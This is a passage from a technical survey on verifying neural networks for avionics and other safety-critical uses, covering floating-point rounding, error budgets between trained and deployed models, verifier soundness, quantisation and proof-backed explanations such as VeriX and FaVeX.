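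Finally, a compiler turns the network into machine instructions. It may combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds only once. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0, because the calculator rounds 1.5129 to 1.51 before it subtracts. With a single rounding at the end, the answer is 0.0029. Libraries also approximate functions such as exp with polynomials, which differ between libraries.

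The hardware then has to add up long lists of numbers, and the order of the additions affects the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in double precision, the usual 64-bit format, with rounding towards minus infinity:

- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the processor rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, and subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0. Subtracting 2⁵³ from itself before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a sum among many units and may combine their results in a different order on each run. The order can also depend on the library, the available memory and the number of images in a batch.

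### A description between the two models

Engineers could deal with these changes by repeating every check on the target. Or they could work out exactly what the training software does and reproduce it, but that software is huge and changes often. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ files. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA propose a method that requires less work and is meant to meet the objectives of the draft standard ED-324.

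The method puts a written description of the network, called the machine learning model description, between the trained model and the inference model. The description contains the operations, their connections and the weights, but no training details such as the learning rate. One team shows that the trained model meets its requirements with some margin. Another team implements the description and shows that the resulting inference model stays within an allowed deviation from the trained model. The second team can show this using only the trained model's predictions, without the true answers.

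Such a description can be more or less detailed. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | What the description fixes | For the sum a + b + c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL0 | The mathematical functions | Add three real numbers |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens on overflow | The numbers are 32-bit floating point |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as exp | Add a and b, then add c |
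| SL3 | The use of registers, memory and special instructions, and the rounding mode | Round a + b to 32 bits, to the nearest value, before adding c |

If the inference model matches the trained model at SL3, their outputs are identical to the last bit. Gauffriau and colleagues had read the draft standard as requiring exact reproduction, but Valot and colleagues report that an earlier attempt at this took a lot of effort. Matching at a lower level takes less effort but allows larger deviations, so the trained model has to meet its requirements by a wider margin.

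### The error budget

Suppose the requirements allow a maximum error of 0.10, and the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.07. The inference model can then deviate from the trained model by up to 0.03 on each test input without exceeding that limit. This follows from the triangle inequality. On test input i, let aᵢ be the trained model's error and bᵢ the inference model's deviation from the trained model, with |bᵢ| ≤ e for every i. The inference model's error is aᵢ + bᵢ, and |aᵢ + bᵢ| ≤ |aᵢ| + e.

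Engineers also set limits on averages, and each kind of average needs its own formula:

- The bias, which is the mean of the errors, grows by at most e in size.
- The mean absolute error (MAE) also grows by at most e.
- The mean squared error (MSE) grows by at most 2e × MAE + e², because (aᵢ + bᵢ)² = aᵢ² + 2aᵢbᵢ + bᵢ², and the mean of aᵢbᵢ is at most e times the mean of |aᵢ|.

The formula Valot and colleagues print for the bias does not match their derivation. In the derivation, the allowed deviation is the limit on the bias minus the measured bias, but the printed formula subtracts the largest single error instead. For their aircraft weight estimator, the limit is 0.03, the measured bias has a size of 0.017 and the largest error is 0.55, so the printed formula would give a negative allowance, which no implementation could meet. They report an allowance of 0.012, so they evidently used the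 derivation.

The formula for the MSE has a more serious fault, since it uses the bias instead of the MAE. Suppose a model has errors of +1 and −1 on two inputs, so its bias is 0 and its MSE is 1. If the inference model deviates by +0.1 and −0.1, the errors become 1.1 and −1.1, and the MSE rises to 1.21. The printed formula allows a rise to only 1.01, because positive and negative errors cancel in the bias even when rounding increases both in magnitude.

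The same fault affects the coefficient of determination, R² = 1 − MSE/V, where V is the variance of the true values. This matters because R² sets the tightest limit for the weight estimator, whose R² is 0.841 and must stay at or above 0.83. With an MSE of 0.005, V is about 0.031, so the MSE can rise by about 0.011 × 0.031, or 0.00035. The MAE is 0.053, and solving e² + 2 × 0.053e = 0.00035 gives an allowed deviation e of about 0.003, whereas Valot and colleagues give 0.008.

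For classifiers, they try different values of e and record how far the accuracy could fall. The worst case can also be counted directly. If no score moves by more than e, an answer can change only when the winning score leads by 2e or less. If a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right, and the winning score leads by 2e or less on 20 of those 950, the inference model will get at least 930 right.

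### Results for two helicopter functions

The weight estimator is a recurrent network that processes 16 successive measurements of 20 quantities. The other use case is a network with three fully connected layers that estimates loads on a helicopter. Valot and colleagues exported both networks to ONNX and generated C code for an embedded PowerPC processor. They also ran them on a server in several number formats. The table gives the largest deviation from the trained model over 4,288 test inputs for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load estimator.

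| Number format | Weight estimator | Load estimator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits and a wider range (BF16) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | 0.1 |

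The code on the embedded processor passes easily, whichever formula sets the limit. For the weight estimator, FP16 passes under the published limit but is borderline under the corrected limit of 0.003. For the load estimator, Valot and colleagues give a limit of 0.015 but reject 14-bit integers and BF16, which deviate by only about 0.01. Using the MAE in the formula gives a limit of about 0.003 here too, which justifies the rejections. A format that exceeds the limit may still meet the requirements, because the formulas assume that every deviation goes in the worst direction. Engineers can check this by measuring the error directly on the target.

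None of the C code generators the researchers considered supported the weight estimator's recurrent layers, so they rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software. They also turned off compiler optimisation.

### What carries a proof across

Valot and colleagues define semantics preservation by the metrics, so if the trained model meets its limits on the test data, the inference model must meet them too. Their calculations show that average performance on those data is preserved. But a local robustness proof covers every input in a box, and they measured the deviation between the two models only at recorded points. They acknowledge that they sampled the deviation for simplicity and that a sound proof of the limit is future work.

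Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every input in a box, the score for "runway" exceeds the score for every other class by at least d. If the inference model changes each score by at most e everywhere in that box, the worst case lowers the runway score by e and raises another by e. The lead is then still at least

d − 2e.

With d = 0.05 and e = 0.01, a lead of 0.03 remains and the property still holds. With d = 0.015 and the same e, the result is negative, so the original proof does not establish the property for the inference model. Engineers therefore need to know the margin d as well as the verifier's yes or no.

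Other properties need similar allowances. To guarantee that an inference model's estimate for a worn bearing stays at or below 50 hours, engineers can prove that the trained model's estimate is at most 50 − e. For stability, the inference model's tolerance is 2e larger than the one proved for the trained model. Monotonicity, which here means that the estimate never rises with wear, has no margin for error. If the trained model returns 100 hours for two levels of wear, the inference model could return 99.99 for the lower level and 100.01 for the higher one. Either the specification has to permit a small rise, or engineers have to prove monotonicity for the inference model itself.

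Cima and colleagues rank the possible relations between the trained model and the inference model by strength. If their outputs are equal for every input, every property carries over. If their outputs are close for every input, properties that hold with enough margin carry over. If their outputs are close only on average, average performance carries over, but a guarantee about every input does not. Sampling supports only this last kind of claim. If the difference between the outputs stays within the set limit for 4,288 independent inputs from service, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.07% of future inputs will exceed it. Valot and colleagues suggest adding such a probability to the model description, though it would not protect against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

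Following the error through the layers can give a bound on e for a whole region. Suppose the two models have the same weights, and their values entering a layer differ by at most e. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to at most L, the weighted sums differ by at most Le + r, where r is the new rounding error. ReLU never increases a difference, so the bound still holds after it. With L = 2, the bound at least doubles at every layer, so an initial bound of 0.00006 grows to at least about 16 after 18 layers.

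Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, encountered this growth with ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. Their method for calculating bounds follows errors more precisely than this simple formula and works for small networks, but the bounds for ResNet18 were too loose to be useful, so they relied on tests instead.

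### Sound on paper, unsound on the target

Rounding can invalidate a verifier's proof even if nobody prunes or quantises the network. Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to exploit this systematically, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They used MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on networks that classify digits and small photographs. For each of several ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, they found images that the network misclassified inside a region that MIPVerify had declared safe. The top class scores for these images were so close that rounding could change which was highest. Jia and Rinard concluded that ad hoc patches are not enough and that a verifier must model the arithmetic of both the network and itself, exactly or conservatively.

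Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the resulting range always contains the network's exact real-valued output. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. They prove that it doesn't guarantee practical soundness, which requires the range to contain every output that the deployed network could produce.

A sum of constants is enough to make their argument. Suppose a verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right. Every step is exact, so it returns the range [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers. But a deployed network that adds the 1 before subtracting outputs 0, which is outside the range. If the verifier had used the same order as the network, it would have bounded 2⁵³ + 1 by [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and the final result by [0, 2], which contains both possible outputs.

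Szász and colleagues prove that interval bound propagation is sound for a deployed network that always uses one known order, provided that the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. They also prove that if the hardware may use any order, the verifier's range misses a possible output for some numbers and some choice of order. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't help. A lower bound would be safe if the verifier used the order that gives the smallest output, but they suspect that finding this order is NP-hard. More advanced methods that write each value as a formula have the same weakness, because they reduce to interval arithmetic, or to something slightly wider, when the inputs are constants. In experiments, every verifier they tested certified some deliberately manipulated networks that could behave differently once deployed.

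The theorem concerns the way current verifiers calculate their bounds, and it leaves room for wider ones. A standard result in numerical analysis covers all orders at once. Barring overflow and underflow, the computed sum of n products wᵢxᵢ differs from the exact sum by at most about

n × u × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic with rounding to the nearest value, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 1,000 products of size 0.01 or less, the bound is about 0.0006. For the sum with 2⁵³, it is about 12, which covers both 0 and 1 but is useless for proving anything precise. A verifier built on this bound would return "unknown" for a network in which huge weights cancel, and it would lose little precision in each layer of an ordinary one. The errors still build up from layer to layer, as they do in Geyer and colleagues' bounds.

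A company that trained its own network and proved a comfortable margin has little reason to worry about deviations of less than a millionth. The risk is greater for a company that relies on a verifier's result to accept a network from an outside supplier, because the supplier could have chosen the weights to exploit what the verifier misses. Research on certifying networks as they run in floating point continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

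### Fixing the order or removing its effect

Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to depend on strong assumptions about the target. The most useful assumption is deterministic execution, where the same input always triggers the same operations in the same order. Plain C code that runs on one processor core comes close to this. Deterministic execution is slower, because parallel hardware gets part of its speed from processing results in whatever order they arrive. The proof also becomes specific to one configuration, so a new compiler version or maths library can make it out of date.

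Fixed-point arithmetic removes the effect of the order instead. It stores a number x as the integer round(x × 2ᶠ), where f is the number of binary digits after the point. Integer addition is exact, so any order gives the same sum unless the sum overflows. For example, if 8-bit hardware clamps every result to the range −128 to 127, then 127 + 1 − 1 gives 126, but 127 − 1 + 1 gives 127. Engineers can rule out overflow with a short proof. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 1,000 products is at most about 16 million, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit integer.

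A repeatable result can still be inaccurate. Geyer and colleagues at Airbus wanted the converted network to choose the same class as the 32-bit original on every test image. An 8-bit version of ResNet18 did so on 85.80% of images, and an 8-bit digit classifier on only 54.69%. Recognising digits is the much easier task, so the low figure may be due more to a fault in the classifier's file, which the team had downloaded ready-made, than to a limit of 8-bit arithmetic.

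With fixed-point numbers, ResNet18 matched the original on every test image once it had 13 binary digits after the point, and the digit classifier needed 11. ResNet18 needed 21 digits when the hardware dropped the extra digits after each multiplication instead of rounding to the nearest value. The team estimated that the fixed-point version could process up to 1,106 images per second on a programmable chip, compared with 243 for the best floating-point version. The matching results come from test images, so they don't show that the two versions agree on every input.

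### Verifying the quantised network itself

If the verifier works on the quantised network, nobody needs to show how far that network deviates from the trained one. The verifier then has to handle rounding as well as ReLUs. Mixed-integer programming can express q = round(x/s) by requiring q to be a whole number with

q − ½ ≤ x/s ≤ q + ½.

The search can become much larger because an 8-bit q can have up to 256 values, while an undecided ReLU has two cases. Bound propagation can instead widen each range by half a step at every rounding, which is sound but less precise.

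In principle, verifying a quantised network needn't be harder than verifying a real-valued one. If the specification is a box of inputs and a simple condition on the outputs, running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, so the problem is still in NP. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić showed in 2021 that it becomes PSPACE-hard if the specification can use bit-vector logic, a language for operations on strings of bits. Researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than any in NP.

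A proof for one number of bits doesn't carry over to another, even a larger one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found in 2020 that adding bits can remove a network's robustness around an input as well as restore it. Rounding a single number shows how this can happen. The value 0.3 becomes 0.5 with one binary digit after the point, 0.25 with two, 0.3125 with four and about 0.297 with six. A requirement that the stored value be at least 0.3 therefore holds, fails, holds and fails as the precision increases. It is therefore better to settle the number format before starting a long verification run.

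### Comparing the two networks

Equivalence checking bounds the difference between the trained network f and the converted network g directly. The specification is

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e for every x in X.

The verifier combines the two networks into one that receives x, runs both and subtracts their outputs. A proof gives the bound e used in the rule d − 2e, and engineers can reuse this bound for every property proved about f on X. The 2026 version of VNN-LIB, the verification competition's specification language, can express this question.

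Bounding the original and quantised networks separately gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(0.74x), quantisation changes the weight to 0.75, and x lies between 0 and 10. The outputs lie in [0, 7.4] and [0, 7.5], so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 7.5. The actual difference is 0.01x, at most 0.1. ReluDiff, a tool that Paulsen, Wang and Wang published in 2020, gives tighter bounds by tracking the difference between matching neurons from layer to layer.

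This works best when the two networks have the same structure and nearly the same weights, as after quantisation. A pruned network that has been trained further may differ too much from the original, even if it has all the required properties. In that case, it is better to verify the pruned network from scratch. An equivalence proof over real numbers does not cover rounding on the target, so e needs an allowance for it.

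### Exchange formats and compilers with proofs

Proving that a conversion is correct requires a precise definition of what the exported file means. ONNX defines its operations mathematically, but Valot and colleagues found that some definitions lack critical details. ONNX also records number types without fully defining what happens when a result is out of range, so it falls short of SL1. The SONNX working group has begun to define a version of ONNX for safety-related uses, with a formal meaning for each operation.

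Gauffriau and colleagues preferred NNEF (Neural Network Exchange Format), a Khronos Group standard. Its text files state every parameter explicitly, including the padding on each side of an image, and the standard formally defines nearly all the operations. It does not formally define the order in which they may run, so the researchers added a definition based on Petri nets, in which tokens show which values are ready. An operation can run once all its inputs have tokens. It then uses up those tokens and produces new ones for its result.

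This definition allows two independent branches of a network to run in either order, or on different processors. The researchers proved that a network divided among several processors in this way behaves like the undivided one. Their model treats each layer as one step, so it doesn't specify the order of the additions within a convolution, which SL2 does.

A verified compiler, such as the one used in avionics, guarantees the step from C source code to binary. If the generated C code performs the network's additions in a fixed order, the binary keeps that order. The guarantee doesn't cover the earlier steps from the training framework to ONNX and from ONNX to C. Code for a graphics processor would need a different compiler.

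Aviation rules also let developers justify these earlier steps by qualifying the conversion tool. Cima and colleagues point out that a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software could insert an error, and such tools face demanding requirements that training software may never meet. In that case, developers can check each conversion instead of the converter. Cima and colleagues suggest converting the exported model back and comparing the result with the original. This would catch a missing layer or a changed weight, but not errors in the two conversions that cancel out. If the exporter writes padding for the right-hand side as padding for the left, and the importer makes the opposite mistake, the restored model matches the original even though the exported file is wrong.

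## Explanations that come with a proof

An inference model can keep every proved property of the trained model and still give its user only a label or a number. A mechanic told to replace a bearing may also want to know which measurements led to that advice. Many explanation tools estimate this from a sample of inputs, and their explanations are often false. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked two such tools, Anchors and SIS, which pick out pixels that should be enough, or nearly enough, to determine a network's answer. On three image tasks, the chosen pixels determined the answer for at most 25% of the images.

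The claim that certain pixels settle the answer is a precise statement about the network, so a verifier can prove or refute it.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Take a rule that recommends replacing a bearing if its vibration is high and either its temperature is high or there is metal in its oil. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the rule is

f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃).

For one bearing all three conditions hold, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1.

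An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values alone guarantee the output. For a classifier f and an input v, a set S of features is sufficient if

f(x) = f(v) for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S.

A sufficient set S is an abductive explanation if removing any feature makes it insufficient. The bearing has two such explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. The first is sufficient because the rule recommends replacement when vibration and temperature are both high, whatever the oil contains. The set {x₂, x₃} is not sufficient, because low vibration would change the output to 0.

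A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change alone can alter the output. A set C can alter the output if

f(x) ≠ f(v) for some x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C,

and C is a contrastive explanation if no smaller set inside it can do the same. The bearing has two of these as well. Lowering the vibration is enough, which gives {x₁}. Otherwise both the temperature and the oil reading must change, which gives {x₂, x₃}.

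A verifier can settle both conditions with one kind of query, by checking whether the output always stays the same when the features in S are fixed and the others vary. A proof establishes that S is sufficient, while any counterexample shows that the features outside S can alter the output. The query is a local robustness specification whose box has zero width in the fixed features.

### The deletion algorithm

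The standard way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all the features and try to remove them one at a time. The bearing example goes as follows when the features are tried in the order x₁, x₂, x₃.

| Feature to remove | Question for the verifier | Answer | Remaining set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | Do x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 guarantee the output? | No, (0, 1, 1) gives 0 | {x₁, x₂, x₃} |
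| x₂ | Do x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1 guarantee the output? | Yes | {x₁, x₃} |
| x₃ | Does x₁ = 1 guarantee the output? | No, (1, 0, 0) gives 0 | {x₁, x₃} |

The result is {x₁, x₃}. One pass is enough, because a set that isn't sufficient can't become sufficient by losing more features. The algorithm had to keep x₁ even while x₂ and x₃ were both fixed, so it must still keep x₁ now that x₂ is free. The order x₁, x₃, x₂ gives the other explanation, {x₁, x₂}.

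A similar pass finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each one only if the remaining free features can still change the output. x₁ can be fixed because (1, 0, 0) still gives 0. Fixing x₂ as well would leave only x₃ free, and x₃ can't change the output by itself, so x₂ has to stay free. x₃ has to stay free for the same reason, so the contrastive explanation is {x₂, x₃}.

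Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. For example, {x₁, x₃} shares x₁ with {x₁} and x₃ with {x₂, x₃}. If an abductive explanation A and a contrastive explanation C had no feature in common, changing only the features in C could alter the output while A stayed fixed. This is impossible because fixing A guarantees the output.

Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation is sufficient. If it weren't, changing some features outside the set would alter the output, and those features would include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the set. The abductive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped.

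### Minimal is not the same as smallest

The deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation, from which no feature can be removed, but another explanation may have fewer features. If the rule were x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), the input (1, 1, 1) would have the abductive explanations {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. If the algorithm tried to remove x₁ first, it would succeed and end with {x₂, x₃}, which is twice as large as necessary.

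Duality gives a way to find a smallest explanation:

1. Propose a smallest set that meets every contrastive explanation found so far.
2. Ask the verifier whether the set is sufficient. If it is, stop.
3. Otherwise, reduce the counterexample to a new contrastive explanation and return to step 1.

For the original bearing rule, the first proposal is the empty set, and the counterexample (0, 1, 1) gives {x₁}. The next proposal is {x₁}, and the counterexample (1, 0, 0) gives {x₂, x₃}. The third proposal, {x₁, x₂}, is sufficient. No single feature is sufficient, because it would have to belong to both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. But the number of contrastive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) consider that such methods often require too much computation for large networks and inputs.

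The cost depends heavily on the kind of model. Here n is the number of features.

| Model | Checking that a set is sufficient | Subset-minimal explanation | Smallest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | One pass through the tree | n passes | NP-hard |
| Linear model | One sum | n sums | Sort the features |
| ReLU network | One verifier query, which can take exponential time | n queries | Up to 2ⁿ queries |

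To check whether a set of fixed features is sufficient in a decision tree, a program can follow the branch that matches v at each question about a fixed feature and both branches at each question about a free one. The set is sufficient if every leaf that some input can reach this way has the same label. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-hard.

Linear models are the easiest case. Suppose the model recommends replacement if a weighted sum of the inputs is at least 0, and the sum for this bearing is 5. Freeing a feature, or letting it vary, can lower the sum by at most some fixed amount, its "drop". If the drops of four features are 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, the first three can be freed together because they lower the sum by at most 4.5. The explanation is then the fourth feature alone. Freeing the fourth feature first could lower the sum to 0, so no other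 feature could be freed and the explanation would contain three features. Freeing features in order of increasing drop always gives a smallest explanation.

Explanations are hardest to find for neural networks, because even after guessing the right set of features, one must prove that no assignment of the features outside it changes the output. Barceló and colleagues showed that this places the problem of deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists in a complexity class that researchers believe is harder than NP.

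### Why images are expensive

The deletion algorithm makes one verifier call per pixel, so a 224 × 224 image needs 50,176 calls. At one second per call, explaining one answer takes about 14 hours. If every call runs to a 60-second limit, it takes about 35 days. Later calls also tend to be harder because more pixels vary by then. In addition, verifiers can't yet handle most networks of the size used for such images.

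When the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm has to keep the pixel. The explanation is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal, so a weak verifier makes explanations larger. If the verifier is unsound, the explanations could be false.

### Allowing only small changes

If the free pixels can take any value, someone could paint a different object over them, so an explanation may have to include most of the image. VeriX, the tool that Wu, Wu and Barrett built, limits each free pixel to a small change:

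|xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every i outside S.

La Malfa and colleagues had earlier used such limits to explain networks that process text. When the output is a number, VeriX requires it to change by at most a set amount δ.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the explanation for a handwritten 2 includes white pixels from the digit and black pixels from the background. Without the white strokes at the bottom, the image could become a 7. If pixels on the left or in the middle turned white, it could become a 0 or a 3.

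VeriX also returns the counterexample for every pixel it keeps, without extra computation. Each counterexample contains a contrastive explanation that includes the kept pixel, because the verifier has already proved that the other changed pixels can't change the answer on their own.

Under this restriction, the explanation carries no guarantee about changes larger than ε, and it depends on the choice of ε. If the network is locally robust at v with radius ε, every pixel can vary and the explanation is empty. In one experiment on handwritten digits of 784 pixels, Bassan and colleagues found that explanations averaged 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 (about two grey levels) and 219 pixels at 0.012 (about three). Slightly different radii can therefore produce very different explanations of the same answer, each with a proof.

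### Asking fewer and easier questions

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which uses binary search to free many pixels with one query. If the verifier proves that a group of pixels can vary, the tool frees them all. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and tries each half. When only one of 1,024 pixels has to stay fixed, this takes 21 queries instead of 1,024. Wu, Li and colleagues report a 90% reduction in time on handwritten digits. They also order the pixels by a sensitivity estimate from bound propagation, and report explanations up to 38% smaller on traffic signs.

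Halving wastes queries when most pixels have to stay. If all 1,024 had to stay, halving would take 2,047 queries. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a tool that starts by halving. Once the verifier fails to free an individual pixel, FaVeX tries the remaining pixels one at a time.

FaVeX also saves work within each query. Consecutive queries differ by only one or a few pixels, so it starts branch and bound from the cases the verifier reached in the previous query. To look for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the answer last time and alters only the new pixel.

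De Palma and Urban compared the three strategies using the same verifier. The table gives averages over 100 images. The digits have 784 pixels, and the other images have 1,024.

| Network | Images | ε | Pixels in the explanation | One pixel at a time | Halving | FaVeX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 ReLUs | Digits | 0.1 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 ReLUs | Traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
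| 100 ReLUs | Digits | 0.2 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 ReLUs | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 ReLUs | Photographs | 2/255 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, reusing earlier cases cut the time for halving from 477 to 275 seconds. Restricting the search for counterexamples then cut it to 55 seconds, and switching to single pixels cut it to 30.

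These savings do not weaken the guarantee, but the explanation is still only subset-minimal, and its size depends on the order in which the pixels are processed. With VeriX's original order, explanations for the same network and traffic signs averaged 852 pixels instead of 287.

### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, the verifier often can't resolve a query. De Palma and Urban tested a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, and allowed the verifier 60 seconds per query. With the usual definition, explaining one photograph took about seven hours, and the verifier found no counterexamples. The explanation contained 731 of the 1,024 pixels, with no indication of which of those mattered.

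One solution is a weaker kind of explanation that sorts the pixels into three groups. The verifier proves that pixels in the first group can vary without changing the prediction, finds a counterexample for each pixel in the second, and times out on those in the third. Later queries also let the third group vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

| Network | Images | ε | Time, usual definition | Time, three groups | Pixels with a counterexample | Unknown pixels |
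| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 layers | Digits | 0.25 | 45 min | 10 min | 160 | 94 |
| 3 layers | Photographs | 8/255 | 2.5 h | 19 min | 210 | 252 |
| 7 layers | Digits | 0.25 | 4 h | 74 min | 207 | 249 |
| 7 layers | Photographs | 16/255 | 7 h | 109 min | 467 | 266 |

The seven-layer results are averages over only three images, and the three-layer results are averages over ten. The size of each explanation is the sum of the last two columns, so the seven-layer network's explanations still include most of the image, on average 58% of a digit and 72% of a photograph.

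A counterexample is also weaker evidence that the new pixel matters in this method than in VeriX. In VeriX, the other free pixels provably can't change the answer by themselves, so any counterexample must depend on the new pixel. Here the unknown pixels vary too, and they might change the answer on their own.

In the paper's own nine-feature example, FaVeX returns an explanation that doesn't meet the published definition, which requires that the verifier can't prove any further feature free to vary. The verifier has freed the first five features, found a counterexample for the sixth and timed out on the seventh. If the seventh stays fixed, the verifier can prove that the eighth is free to vary along with the first five. But FaVeX lets the seventh vary too when it tests the eighth, finds a counterexample, and puts the eighth among the most important features. FaVeX's explanations are still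 sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary.

### Smaller stand-ins for the network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation each query needs by replacing the network with a smaller one. The method merges neurons that behave alike over the inputs in question and replaces their effect on the next layer with a range. For example, if a neuron's output always lies between 0.98 and 1 and the next layer multiplies it by 3, the smaller network adds the range [2.94, 3] instead of calculating the neuron's output.

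The smaller network's output is therefore also a range, which always contains the true output. If the range for the winning class lies above the ranges for all other classes, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the method proceeds in two steps:

1. Run the original network on the input that caused the failure. If its answer changes, the feature must stay in the explanation.
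2. If its answer doesn't change, split some of the merged neurons and ask again.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs. When only the third input is fixed, the smallest version gives the winning class a range of [17, 59] and the other class [4, 28], which overlap. After one split, the ranges are [37, 55] and [8, 22], so the third input alone is sufficient. (They simplified the merging rule for this illustration, and the simplified rule isn't sound in general.)

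The experiments used a fully connected network with 200-neuron layers for digits, and small convolutional networks for photographs and traffic signs. The method started with 10% of the neurons and added 10% at each refinement.

| Images | ε | Time per image, original network | Time per image, merged neurons | Pixels at the time limit, original network | Pixels at the time limit, merged neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
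| Digits | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| Photographs | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Without a limit, both approaches reach the same explanation, so the method's explanation is minimal unless someone stops it early. Even then, the explanation is sufficient.

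However, the radii are very small. The radius for photographs is about a quarter of a grey level, which is less than an 8-bit image can record.

### Regions instead of fixed values

An abductive explanation fixes some features at exact values, which can be too narrow for measurements. If a patient's age is part of the explanation, the guarantee applies to a patient of exactly 54 but not to one of 55. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, instead look for a formula φ such that

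if x satisfies φ, then f(x) = c,

where c is the class to be explained. The formula can relate several features to each other.

Suppose a model answers "high risk" if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, each input ranges from 0 to 4, and a patient has x₁ = x₂ = 2. Fixing only one input at 2 doesn't guarantee the answer, because the other could fall to 0. So the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, which covers just the point (2, 2). The formula x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 covers about 72% of the possible inputs and also shows that a high value of one input can make up for a low value of the other.

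Labbaf and colleagues find such formulas by Craig interpolation. An SMT solver receives two statements, "the input is (2, 2)" and "the answer is not high risk", and proves that they can't both be true. The proof adds x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 2 to get x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4, which contradicts x₁ + x₂ < 3. An interpolant is a formula in the inputs that follows from the first statement and contradicts the second. Both x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 qualify, as does any threshold in between. Different interpolation algorithms choose different interpolants, and weaker conditions cover more inputs.

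Computing a space explanation takes a single solver call instead of one per feature. For a heart attack classifier with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds and 13 calls for an abductive explanation. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, it took about 10 seconds. As image size increased from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while the running time for space explanations stayed fairly stable. Adding layers slowed the space explanation method more, probably because its general-purpose solver lacks techniques specific to neural networks.

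The formulas are hard to read. The heart attack explanations contained 51 inequalities on average, and those for digits had at least 209 whenever they covered more than the original image. Removing every unnecessary inequality reduced the 51 inequalities to about 4 but took 17 seconds, and the same step timed out for the digits and for a classifier of obesity levels.

A user can instead keep all but two features fixed and ask how those two interact. In one result, the heart attack classifier predicts high risk as age rises and blood pressure falls. Labbaf and colleagues describe this as similar to a real-world relationship, but doctors normally treat high blood pressure as the risk factor. The proof shows only that the network behaves this way, so someone still has to find out whether the network, the data or the interpretation is wrong.

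### Networks built to be explained

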